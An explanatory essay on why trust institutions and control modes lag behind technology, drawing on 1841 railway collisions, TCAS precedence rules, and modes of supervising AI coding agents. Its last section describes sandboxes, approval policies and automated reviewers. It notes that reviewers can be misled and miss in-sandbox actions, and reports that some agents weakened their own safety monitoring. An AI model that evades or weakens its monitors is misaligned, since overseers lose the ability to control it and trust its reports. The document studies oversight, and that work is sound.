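# Why institutions of trust and control develop more slowly than the machines they govern

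## What trust institutions and control modes are, and how they can lag behind technology

Trust institutions are lasting arrangements, such as inspection, insurance, licensing, incident reporting and liability, that let people rely on a system they cannot check themselves. Control modes are settled divisions of authority between people and machines that determine who acts, who watches, who may intervene, and whose instruction prevails in a conflict. A machine in wide use needs both, and both often take longer to build than the machine did. A technology's institutional lag is the time between its coming into wide use and the arrival of trust institutions and control modes that work for it. Sociologists, historians and lawyers have described such lags for factories, railways, aircraft and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They disagree about how long the lags last, and some doubt that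 "lag" is the right word.

### The Western Railroad collision

On October 5, 1841, two Western Railroad passenger trains collided head-on at full speed on a single track at Chester, in western Massachusetts. The company had finished its line from Worcester to the New York border only the day before. According to Wikipedia's *List of rail accidents (before 1880)*, a conductor and a passenger died and seventeen people were injured.

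Investigators did not blame the equipment on either train. The eastbound train was fifty minutes late at Chester village, and the company's printed rules required its conductor, Warren, to wait for the westbound train. He went on and died in the crash. The chief engineer had also written an order telling Warren, if he was running late, to wait an hour at Pittsfield and stay an hour behind schedule for the rest of the journey. The engineer gave the order to the conductor of the morning train going west, who met Warren at Pittsfield but failed to hand it over.

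A committee of the state legislature examined the Chester collision along with three other accidents on the line. One was a runaway at Springfield in December 1840, when a heavy engine with a train of empty cars slid down an incline and through the brick wall of the engine house, killing four employees. The committee thought the freight cars had too few brakes, and by the time it reported, the company had fitted brakes to all of them. Fitting a part like this would not have prevented the Chester collision. The railroad had no telegraph in 1841, so once two trains had left their stations, nobody could tell either crew where the other was. The railroad used a timetable, the conductors' watches and slips of paper to keep trains apart, and these worked only if people did what others expected of them.

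The sociologist James Beniger treated episodes of this kind as the start of a wider "crisis of control". In *The Control Revolution* (1986), he argues that control of markets and government had depended on personal relationships and face-to-face dealings until industrial transport and manufacturing broke that order, and that bureaucratic organisation and new means of communication later restored control. Control in Beniger's sense requires someone to compare the present state of a thing with a goal and to communicate about the difference, and the Western could do neither for a moving train. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a short summary of Beniger's account, lists what the company adopted: synchronised watches, regular data collection, formal decision rules, and three regional offices with firm lines of authority.

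The Western already had a printed rule that would have prevented the collision, so the usual account, in which a company without rules learns from a disaster to write some, is too simple. The company seems to have lacked a dependable way to get orders delivered and obeyed, and that took longer to develop. In January 1846 the retiring president, George Bliss, was still urging stockholders to make the head of the company a full-time executive living on the line, and complained that no more than two of the nine directors lived within about forty miles of it. Daniel McCallum of the New York and Erie Railroad drew up the first formal organisational chart in 1855, according to Slate's *The First Modern Organizational Chart Is a Thing of Beauty* (2014), partly to cope with the many reports that the telegraph had made available. *Managing Big Business* dates the basic structure of the American corporation,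 which the large railroads worked out, to between 1850 and 1880.

### Hybrid systems and their control modes

A train and its crew form a hybrid human-machine system, in which people and machines share a task and the outcome depends on both. Pilots with an autopilot form one too, as does a programmer with an AI agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction). On the Western, the control mode put the conductor in charge of the train. He followed standing rules about when to wait, and written orders could add to those rules. The gap in this control mode was that nobody knew when an order had failed to arrive.

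In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale for dividing control between humans and computers. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one, and the human still acts. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own. It always reports to the human afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all. The step from 5 to 6 matters most for supervision, because from level 6 the computer can act even if the operator is distracted. The scale is rough, since a single system may gather information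 at a high level and act at a low one. It also does not specify who should prevail when human and machine disagree.

### Why strangers need institutions

Passengers on the Western took no part in its control mode and could not inspect it, so they had to decide how far to rely on the railway. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is. Frederiksen explains that the sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust as a response to complexity. In Luhmann's account, there are far more possible futures than anyone can work through, so people act on confidence in some of their expectations.

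Lynne Zucker's 1986 essay on the American economy between 1840 and 1920, reprinted in Bachmann and Zaheer's *Landmark Papers on Trust*, distinguishes three sources of trust. The first is past dealings, as when a shopkeeper gives credit to a customer who has always paid. The second is shared characteristics, such as family, religion or ethnic background, which lead people to expect shared habits. The third is formal institutions, such as professional licences, audits, insurance policies and escrow accounts. Zucker argued that immigration, internal migration and the instability of firms weakened the first two sources in this period, and that formal institutions developed to replace them.

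Past dealings are also a poor guide to the safety of complex machines, because disasters are rare. In the 1870s about one rail passenger in four and a half million in Massachusetts was injured through no fault of their own. Someone who rode twice a day for fifty years, or some 36,500 journeys, had less than a one in a hundred chance of such an injury. That passenger could not have learned from a lifetime of safe travel whether the railway was ten times safer or ten times more dangerous than its rivals. Sharing a background with the conductor helps even less, since a conductor from one's own town or church may still carry a slow watch. Only someone who pools the records of many journeys, or examines the equipment and the rules directly, can know much about the risk.

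The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave institutions less weight. Shapiro (2016), in *The Social Control Of Impersonal Trust*, first published in 1987, disputes his claim that social relations, rather than contracts or authority structures, "are mainly responsible" for trust in economic life, and objects that he never defined trust. The claim is plausible for people inside a company who deal with each other every day, but it explains much less about why a passenger would trust an engineer they will never meet. Mollering (2005), in *Understanding trust from the perspective of sociological neo-institutionalism*, raises a different problem, which is that once people rely on an institution, they have to trust the institution itself. A certificate helps a stranger only if the certifier is competent and honest, which the stranger can seldom check. An institution can therefore produce misplaced trust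 as readily as calibrated trust.

### Three accounts of lag

The sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He divided culture into a material part (tools, buildings, machines) and a non-material part (customs, beliefs, laws), and held that the material part now changes first and faster. Until the non-material part adjusts, people live in what he called maladjustment. In one of his examples, industrial machinery injured workers for decades while the law of employers' liability still suited small workshops. John Mueller objected in 1938 that Ogburn was comparing things with no common measure, so nobody could say how long a lag was. C. Wright Mills complained in *The Sociological Imagination* (1959) that the theory presents value judgements as statements about a sequence in time, since calling a law late assumes that it ought to have come.

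The dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) has less to do with speed than with what people know while they can still change a technology cheaply. Early on, they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they do, the technology is entrenched and change is expensive, largely because of the installed base, the machines already in use when someone proposes a rule. Collingridge advised proceeding in small steps and preferring designs that people can alter later. The Western Railroad had done something similar. In 1836 its engineers asked to grade the road for two tracks, although the company meant to lay only one, and the board let them widen it where they saw fit. The builders made the deep cuts and most of the masonry wide enough for a second line. By the end of 1851 the company had laid double track, which keeps trains running in opposite directions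 apart, along 46 of its 156 miles.

Lawyers call the law's lag behind technology the "pacing problem". Larry Downes gave a popular version of the idea in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant and his co-editors developed it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant argues that many legal frameworks are written as if the technology they cover will not change and, separately, that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower.

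These accounts lead to different remedies. If Marchant is right, quicker lawmaking and rules with built-in review dates would close much of the gap. On Collingridge's view, a quick legislature would still act in ignorance and might entrench the wrong rule. Ogburn expected adjustment eventually but offered no way to predict when. The Western collision fits none of these accounts perfectly. The railroad's managers foresaw the danger of two trains on one track and had a rule against it, so the collision came from the difficulty of making that rule work every day rather than from ignorance or slow rule-making.

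### How to date a lag

The length of a lag depends on how we date its start and end. We can reasonably date the start from when the technology comes into wide use or from when people first recognise a serious harm, and the end from the first rule against that harm or the first rule that measurably reduces it. Head-on and timetable collisions on American railways show how much these choices matter.

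| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Western line opens to the New York border, October 1841 | Printed waiting rule, already in force that month | None |
| First fatal head-on collision of passenger traffic in the United States, 1837 | The same waiting rule | Four years at most |
| The same collision, 1837 | Start of a seven-year run of very low passenger casualties in Massachusetts, 1871 | 34 years |
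| The same collision, 1837 | National reform of railway timekeeping after the Kipton wreck, 1891 | 54 years |

The table includes later dates because the early rules kept failing. In 1853 a conductor on the Providence and Worcester Railroad entered a stretch of single track with four minutes to spare when the timetable required five, and thirteen people died, according to Wikipedia. At Kipton, Ohio, in 1891, a watch that was four minutes off led to a collision that killed eight people. The railroads hired a Cleveland jeweller, Webb Ball, to investigate, and HistoryNet credits him with the timekeeping standards that followed, which specified the watches conductors could use. These standards came half a century after the Western began synchronising its watches.

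The date at which a rule "measurably works" is also the hardest to establish. The figures for the 1870s come from *The Revere Revelation*, a chapter by Charles Francis Adams, then a Massachusetts railroad commissioner. In the seven years after the Revere disaster of 1871, the state's railways carried at least 230 million passengers, of whom 50 were injured by causes beyond their control and two died. But Adams was reporting on a period of his own oversight, and his count begins just after one disaster and stops just before the next, at Wollaston in 1878. British returns are even more favourable to early regulation. The Peel Web reproduces a Board of Trade return that lists 131 injuries in the last five months of 1840 and 72 in the whole of 1841, a fall from about 26 a month to 6. Collisions caused by mismanagement also dropped markedly. On that evidence, Britain had closed much of the gap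 about eleven years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. However, the return is incomplete, and seventeen months is a short period from which to infer a lasting effect.

The same choices complicate any estimate for AI. People disagree even about when wide use began, and the view of AI as a normal technology implies a later starting date than critics of that view would accept.

### Whether law lags at all

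Several scholars think it is misleading to say that law and other institutions lag behind technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), points out that contract, negligence, property and criminal law apply to a new technology from the first day. New conduct may need a special rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or its purpose may have disappeared. These problems need different remedies, and describing them all as slow law hides the differences between them. Meg Leta Jones, in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), adds that the idea of a lag treats technology as developing on its own, when law helps decide which technologies people build. Sheila Jasanoff makes the broadest version of this criticism in *States of Knowledge* (2004), where her idea of co-production holds that societies form their technical knowledge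 and social order together, so neither develops ahead of the other.

The history of the Western railway supports them to a surprising degree. Massachusetts chartered the company, lent it about four million dollars in state bonds, which was more than its private stockholders put in, and chose some of its directors. A legislative inquiry in 1840 led to a law that barred the treasurer and the general agent from the board. Law was thus shaping the railway before the line was finished. Such influence may not last indefinitely. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay by aelkus on rival meanings of control, draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner to suggest that social choices matter most while a design is still changing, and that a mature technology has effects only loosely connected with its origins.

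General law applied to railway injuries from the start, but it did little for the injured, which is the best answer to the objection. American Heritage describes two early claims that the Massachusetts Supreme Court rejected. A widow named Hewins lost her case because the court held that the right to sue had died with the victim. An engineer named Farwell sued after a careless switchman derailed his locomotive and he lost a hand. The judges rejected his claim because they thought anyone who freely chose such well-paid work also accepted the risk of a fellow worker's carelessness. Existing law covered both cases, but it left the cost of accidents with the people least able to prevent them, until state legislatures began to change the rule on deaths.

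So the critics are right that statutes and doctrines often exist early and sometimes precede the machine. Their argument is weaker against a claim about working institutions, meaning people with the authority, information and money to make a rule effective. The conductor's waiting rule was in print in 1841, just as the first laws on steam boilers came well before boilers stopped exploding in large numbers. This narrower claim is harder to test, because the start of a working institution is harder to date than a statute. A historian needs accident records good enough to show a change, and in many industries nobody kept such records until the institution itself existed.

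## Deciding whether the person or the machine prevails: collision avoidance in aircraft

Modern airliners carry a device that detects other aircraft on a collision course and instructs the crew to climb or descend. Its American name is TCAS, for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, calls such equipment ACAS. The first legal requirement to carry the device came 37 years after the accident that started the work. Another ten years passed before ICAO settled what a pilot should do when the device and the air traffic controller give opposite instructions. During those ten years, 71 people died when two aircraft collided even though the device was working normally on both.

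### How the system works

Airliners have transponders, radios that reply when a ground radar interrogates them. TCAS sends its own interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, about once a second for those getting close. It calculates the distance from the time a reply takes and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. The reply normally includes the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS needs no equipment on the ground, but it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or off.

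The computer then estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest. A booklet on TCAS by the US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, gives the formula for this time, which engineers call tau:

tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

Time is more useful than distance for judging when to issue an alert. Two jets that meet head-on at a combined 900 knots cover two nautical miles in eight seconds, while a jet overtaking another with a 60-knot advantage needs two minutes. The computer estimates how long the aircraft will take to close the distance between them and how long they will take to reach the same height, and it normally issues an alert only if both times are short. An aircraft that drifts slowly closer could come dangerously near while the estimated time to close the distance is still long, so at close range the computer uses fixed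 limits on distance and height instead.

At cruising heights, the first alert, a traffic advisory, comes about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. A voice announces "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. A resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb", follows at about 35 seconds. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers exchange messages by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The system never calls for a turn because it cannot measure bearings accurately enough. The pilot has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre, aiming to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, the system calls for 2,500.

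The German federal accident bureau's account of the Überlingen collision, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), contains figures that show how accurate the estimate can be. The two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots. They were 9.94 nautical miles apart at the traffic advisory and 7.11 at the resolution advisory, which gives a tau of 50 seconds and then 36. They collided 50 seconds after the first alert and 36 seconds after the second.

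TCAS belongs at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but that does not settle whether the pilot may refuse its advice.

### From the Grand Canyon to the 1993 requirement

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, airlines and aviation authorities began to look for a device that could serve as a last resort when air traffic control failed. According to the FAA's history, the first designs were passive and did not communicate with the other aircraft. They proved impractical, largely because both pilots could dodge in the same direction. Designs of the late 1960s and early 1970s did communicate, and they worked in staged encounters. But the FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would raise so many false alarms near busy airports that crews would stop believing the warnings. The systems also protected only against aircraft with the same equipment.

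Engineers got round this second difficulty in the mid-1970s with the Beacon Collision Avoidance System, which relied on the transponders that all airliners, military aircraft and many private planes already carried. These existing transponders made the change easier, since the first airline to buy the system would get protection from most of the traffic around it.

After a light aircraft and an airliner collided over San Diego in 1978, the FAA stepped up its work on collision avoidance. In 1981 it decided to develop TCAS from the beacon system. Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the displays hidden from the pilots, so that observers could judge the advice before anyone acted on it. In 1987 Piedmont flew another 1,200 hours with the displays visible and let pilots follow the advice. United and Northwest later added roughly 4,500 hours between them.

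By then Congress had lost patience. After another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, it passed a law requiring TCAS, and later extended the deadline from the end of 1991 to the end of 1993. According to BFU, the American requirement for civil aircraft with more than 30 seats dates from December 30, 1993. Europe required TCAS from January 2000, with exemptions until September 2001, and ICAO made it mandatory worldwide from 2003.

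The FAA's safety studies predicted that TCAS would cut near collisions by more than 90 per cent, although it would also cause a few. Other predictions were less accurate. Analysts had calculated that in 90 per cent of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet to resolve a conflict, and so would seldom disturb other traffic. In service, crews often moved much further, which made controllers' work harder. Version 7.0 of the software, which the industry approved in 1997, was partly meant to reduce the number of advisories and the size of the manoeuvres.

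### Two crews, two sets of instructions

Controllers keep aircraft apart, and their instructions normally bind the crew. TCAS is meant for when this fails. However, a controller who notices a conflict late will try to fix it at about the time TCAS issues its own instruction. In 2001 the controller could not see TCAS instructions on a display, and learned of them only if a pilot found time to report them by radio.

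On January 31, 2001, a Japan Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet near the Japanese city of Yaizu while a Boeing 747 of the same airline climbed across its path towards 39,000 feet. According to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, the controller noticed the conflict when the aircraft were about ten miles apart and told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. At the same moment, TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. A press report, *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss*, adds that the controller was a trainee who should have given the order to another aircraft, and that his instructor overlooked the mistake.

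The 747's captain acknowledged the controller's instruction and began to descend. He could see the DC-10's vapour trail, judged that a descent would clear it, and believed that the controller had taken the whole situation into account. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS and also descended. After 15 seconds the DC-10 received an "increase descent" advisory, and after 31 seconds the 747 received an "increase climb" advisory. According to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*, the 747's captain thought a climb would be more dangerous because the aircraft lacked thrust and might stall, so he pitched down further. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up, and the 747 passed beneath them.

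Eurocontrol puts the vertical gap at 130 feet. Fullbrook (2002) gives 10 metres (33 feet), which matches the 747 captain's report. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people. The violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

In an interim report in June 2001, Japanese investigators recommended a study of how pilots react when collision warnings sound, as described in The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). In their final report, dated July 12, 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen, they asked ICAO to stress the importance of following an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

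On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were both at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was handling all the centre's traffic from two adjacent workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alarm about two minutes before the aircraft collided and tried eleven times to ring the Zurich controller. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the recorders.

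| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot starts down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot complies within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the crew acknowledges it | |
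| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out at once that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The discussion ended when the controller called again and made matters worse by saying the other aircraft was on the right when it was on the left. All 69 people on the Tupolev died, as did the two pilots of the Boeing, who had followed the procedure correctly.

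The BFU thinks the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. They had already heard a warning and were expecting to manoeuvre when the controller gave an order that seemed to resolve their uncertainty. TCAS contradicted that order seven seconds later. The commander apparently did not consider that the other aircraft would receive the opposite advisory.

### What the rules required

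Accounts differ on whether the international rules of the time did not address such a conflict or were merely unclear about it, and the answer depends on which document one reads. In August 2002 ICAO's secretary general wrote to member states about both events. The letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), lists the provisions then in force, and BFU quotes several of them at greater length.

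Annex 2, the Rules of the Air, allowed but did not require pilots to manoeuvre in response to a resolution advisory if that would best avert a collision. The operating procedures for pilots described the advisories as assistance, preserved the commander's "best judgement and full authority", and did not cover contrary orders from a controller. The procedures for controllers forbade them to redirect an aircraft following an advisory, but only after the pilot had reported it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported its advisory after 23 seconds, and the Tupolev's crew made no such report.

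Other ICAO texts were much firmer. In guidance attached to Annex 10, ICAO warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, though BFU thought this a poor place for the warning because Annex 10 consists mainly of technical specifications. ICAO had also addressed the exact case in training guidance circulated in August 1997, advising that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS should follow TCAS. BFU mistakenly lists the 2002 letter among the documents published before the accident, but the training guidance reproduced in the letter dates from 1997.

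The main operating rules did not specify whether a controller's instruction or a TCAS advisory took precedence, although the guidance did. Airlines and manufacturers had to interpret this for themselves. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions and a visual lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision and treated the "climb" advisory as a recommendation, yet on another page it prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. The maker of both aircraft's TCAS units called the system a "backup" to air traffic control in its pilots' guide, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator, by contrast, had told its crews never to manoeuvre against an advisory.

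This mattered more than an ordinary difference between two companies' manuals because TCAS depends on cooperation. According to ICAO's training guidance, when a pilot ignores an advisory, the other aircraft's system has fewer choices. The other crew is then worse off than if the disobedient aircraft had carried no TCAS. As on the Western Railroad, a written instruction that would have prevented the accident already existed, but it had not become the rule people worked by.

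### Why ICAO put the machine first

On October 1, 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS advisories whatever the controller had told them. ICAO changed its regulations in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. The new provision, quoted in the ACAS II Bulletin, requires pilots to follow the advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Wind shear and ground proximity warnings also take precedence over TCAS, so the order of precedence covers other machines as well as people.

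Either rule, controller first or machine first, would have prevented both accidents if both crews had followed it. Under a controller-first rule, the Boeing at Überlingen would have ignored its advisory and stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Near Yaizu, the DC-10 would have held its altitude, and the 747 would have passed about 1,300 feet below it. The two accidents therefore do not by themselves show that the machine should come first.

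The better argument for following TCAS is that it has better information than the controller. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every twelve seconds, and the other aircraft had already left 36,000 feet when the controller told the Tupolev's crew it was there. TCAS updates its estimate every second and coordinates the two aircraft directly. It also gives an instruction only after the controller has let them get too close, which is a reason not to rely on the controller at that point.

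The case for letting the pilot decide rests on the long-standing principle that the commander has final responsibility for the aircraft. TCAS also has blind spots. It depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and it cannot account for obstacles or aircraft without transponders. BFU accepted the principle but replied that in those few seconds a pilot has no better basis for a decision than the advisory. Eyesight is certainly not a better basis. The Japanese investigators found it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movement correctly at high speed and altitude until that aircraft is very close, and the 747's captain had made his decision in excellent visibility.

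### The software learns to reverse

A rule of precedence does nothing for a crew that obeys when the other crew does not. The remedy for this is a reversal, in which TCAS withdraws its first instruction and issues the opposite one to each aircraft. The version on the Japanese aircraft, 6.04a, could not do this in an encounter like theirs. Version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen carried, could, but only under strict conditions:

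- at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory, and at least four remained before the predicted collision;
- the new direction promised a greater vertical gap than the old one, and one of more than 100 feet;
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction.

The designers set these limits because frequent reversals would have undermined crews' trust. The conditions for a reversal never arose at Überlingen because both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, and eight seconds before the collision they were still less than 100 feet apart in height.

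Version 7.1 permits additional reversals when one aircraft chases another up or down in this way. The industry approved its standard in June 2008, almost six years after the collision, and the FAA expected the first units in operation by 2010 or 2011. It also expected older versions to stay in use for the foreseeable future where regulators allowed them. Europe has since made version 7.1 compulsory.

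### Training, displays and compliance

The crew of the Tupolev had passed a TCAS course but had done the practical part in a parked aircraft. The airline had no simulator with TCAS, and its pilots had reportedly never received an advisory in flight. TCAS was not required inside Russia, and the instructor had made only four flights abroad with it in the first half of 2002. In its 2002 letter, ICAO asked states to have crews demonstrate the correct response in their regular proficiency checks. The FAA now recommends simulator sessions as the standard form of training, partly because some pilots see few advisories in normal flying.

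Controllers needed new instructions and new displays, and the displays took longer to arrive. Under the American rules, a controller who hears that a crew is following an advisory must not contradict it, and is no longer responsible for that aircraft's separation once the manoeuvre begins. This still depends on the crew's voice report, and in the FAA's booklet on version 7.1, crews still announce "TCAS climb" by radio. The TCAS equipment of 2002 could in principle have sent its advisories automatically to the ground, where a display would have warned the Zurich controller, but nobody had activated the function. BFU asked ICAO to develop it.

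The FAA and Eurocontrol had been monitoring TCAS since the early 1990s, comparing reports from pilots and controllers with radar data. Their programmes were separate from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the general American channel for reporting incidents. They found that pilots sometimes moved the wrong way when they heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that they should climb or descend less steeply. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

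How far the 2003 rule itself changed behaviour is harder to judge, because the review that led to version 7.1 covered operations from 2000 onwards and does not cleanly compare the periods before and after the change. In January 2022 Eurocontrol was still reminding pilots to follow advisories even when they believe they can see the other aircraft. Such evidence shows that mistakes persisted, but not how common they were. Crews can prevent many unnecessary advisories by climbing or descending more slowly over the last 1,000 feet before their assigned height, but the FAA reports that most do not. Some airlines worry about fuel, or about the autopilot missing the height.

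Precedence also matters only in the last half-minute. Ten of BFU's nineteen recommendations went to the Swiss regulator, on matters such as staffing, telephones, conflict alerts and maintenance. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, thought they still gave too little attention to planning the maintenance work. Johnson believed the Swiss had well-documented safety procedures but lacked the people and experience to carry them out, and so missed the lessons of two earlier incidents.

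### How far the case generalises

The history of TCAS suggests that control modes develop in a general order. Engineers first introduce an aid without changing anyone's authority. Conflicts over that authority are rare because they require both a failure of the normal arrangement and an instruction at the wrong moment, so years can pass before a serious one occurs. A rule then settles who prevails, and training, displays and software later change to match it. For TCAS, the American requirement came in 1993, the first of the two accidents in 2001, the rule in 2003 and the revised software standard in 2008.

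By 1997, ICAO was correctly telling pilots in its training guidance to follow the collision-avoidance advisory, and some national authorities had already told their pilots to do so. It took two accidents to move this instruction from guidance into the international operating rules.

In several respects this was also an easy case. TCAS has one narrow task and recommends movement only up or down. Its developers could run millions of simulated encounters before anyone had to rely on it, but an AI agent's open-ended task is harder to simulate. Many TCAS advisories are unnecessary, but an unneeded climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm, whereas ignoring a necessary advisory can be fatal. The pilot also keeps control of the aircraft, whereas software on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the stabiliser itself. And aviation already had an international body that could present the same rule to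 airlines in Russia and Bahrain, the home states of the two operators at Überlingen.

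## How people supervise AI agents

Some airline pilots rarely receive a TCAS instruction, and when one comes they now know whether to follow it or the air traffic controller. A programmer supervising an AI agent may face a decision every few seconds, nearly all of them trivial, and has no comparable rule for telling which ones matter. Agent developers offer several control modes, from approval of every action to supervision by another AI system. Most of the evidence about these modes comes from programming, which made up nearly half of agents' actions on Anthropic's developer platform, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

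### Five control modes

In the strictest mode, the user approves each action. Before running a command, the agent shows it to the user and waits for a yes or no, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Each answer takes little effort, but a working day can bring hundreds of requests, and the text of a command seldom makes clear how it will affect the rest of a project. This mode fails when users click yes out of habit.

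Users can instead set permissions in advance. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes two layers of settings. A sandbox, or sealed-off working area, limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask before continuing. The user deals with a settings file instead of a stream of requests, and most of the effort comes at the start, when they have to guess what might go wrong. The usual failure is an overly broad rule. A user who tires of approving Python scripts may allow every command that begins with "python", even though a Python script can do almost anything.

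A user can also let the agent run, watch its log of actions and written reasoning, and interrupt if something looks wrong (level 6). This takes continuous attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched their agents live. Instead, they glanced at the log or noticed when a run was taking unusually long. They also found an agent's stated reasons could be confident but wrong. One developer said that redirecting an agent midway seldom worked, so it was easier to stop it and start again.

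These developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. They looked at the lines the agent had changed or tried out the program. This was difficult because they had not written the code and so understood it only superficially. Each time the agent fixed a mistake, they also had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. Many took shortcuts, assuming that the agent had followed the plan it showed them or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

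In the newest mode, another AI system checks the agent's requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026. When the agent wants to act outside its sandbox, a separate model judges the request against the user's intentions and the security policy. The person sees only what the reviewer passes on, and spends almost no effort. But OpenAI's testers found that the reviewer can be misled, and it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. In October 2026 OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

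### How attention runs out

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all takes about 33 minutes of every hour. One person therefore can't keep up with two such agents, even if they do nothing else and lose no time switching between them.

Trębacz and colleagues give figures from inside OpenAI that show how much the other modes reduce the need for human approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The table applies these proportions to the agent with 200 actions an hour.

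| What the person must answer | Requests per hour | Attention per hour | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 33 minutes | 1.8 |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 14 | 2.4 minutes | 25 |
| Only what the automated reviewer cannot settle | One every 17 hours | Under a second | No practical limit |

With savings this large, users unsurprisingly loosen the controls when the software lets them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority inside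 OpenAI had allowed every command starting with "python".

Experience has a similar effect. In Anthropic's earlier study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead step in when needed. That may be right, but the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Anthropic's model attributed 32% of interruptions to users correcting the agent or supplying missing technical details, and 17% to the agent being slow or doing too much.

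The agent can also stop and ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This saves the user from watching, but it works only when the model detects that it is uncertain. On the developer platform, humans were involved in 67% of actions on complex work, compared with 87% on simple work.

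### The ironies of automation

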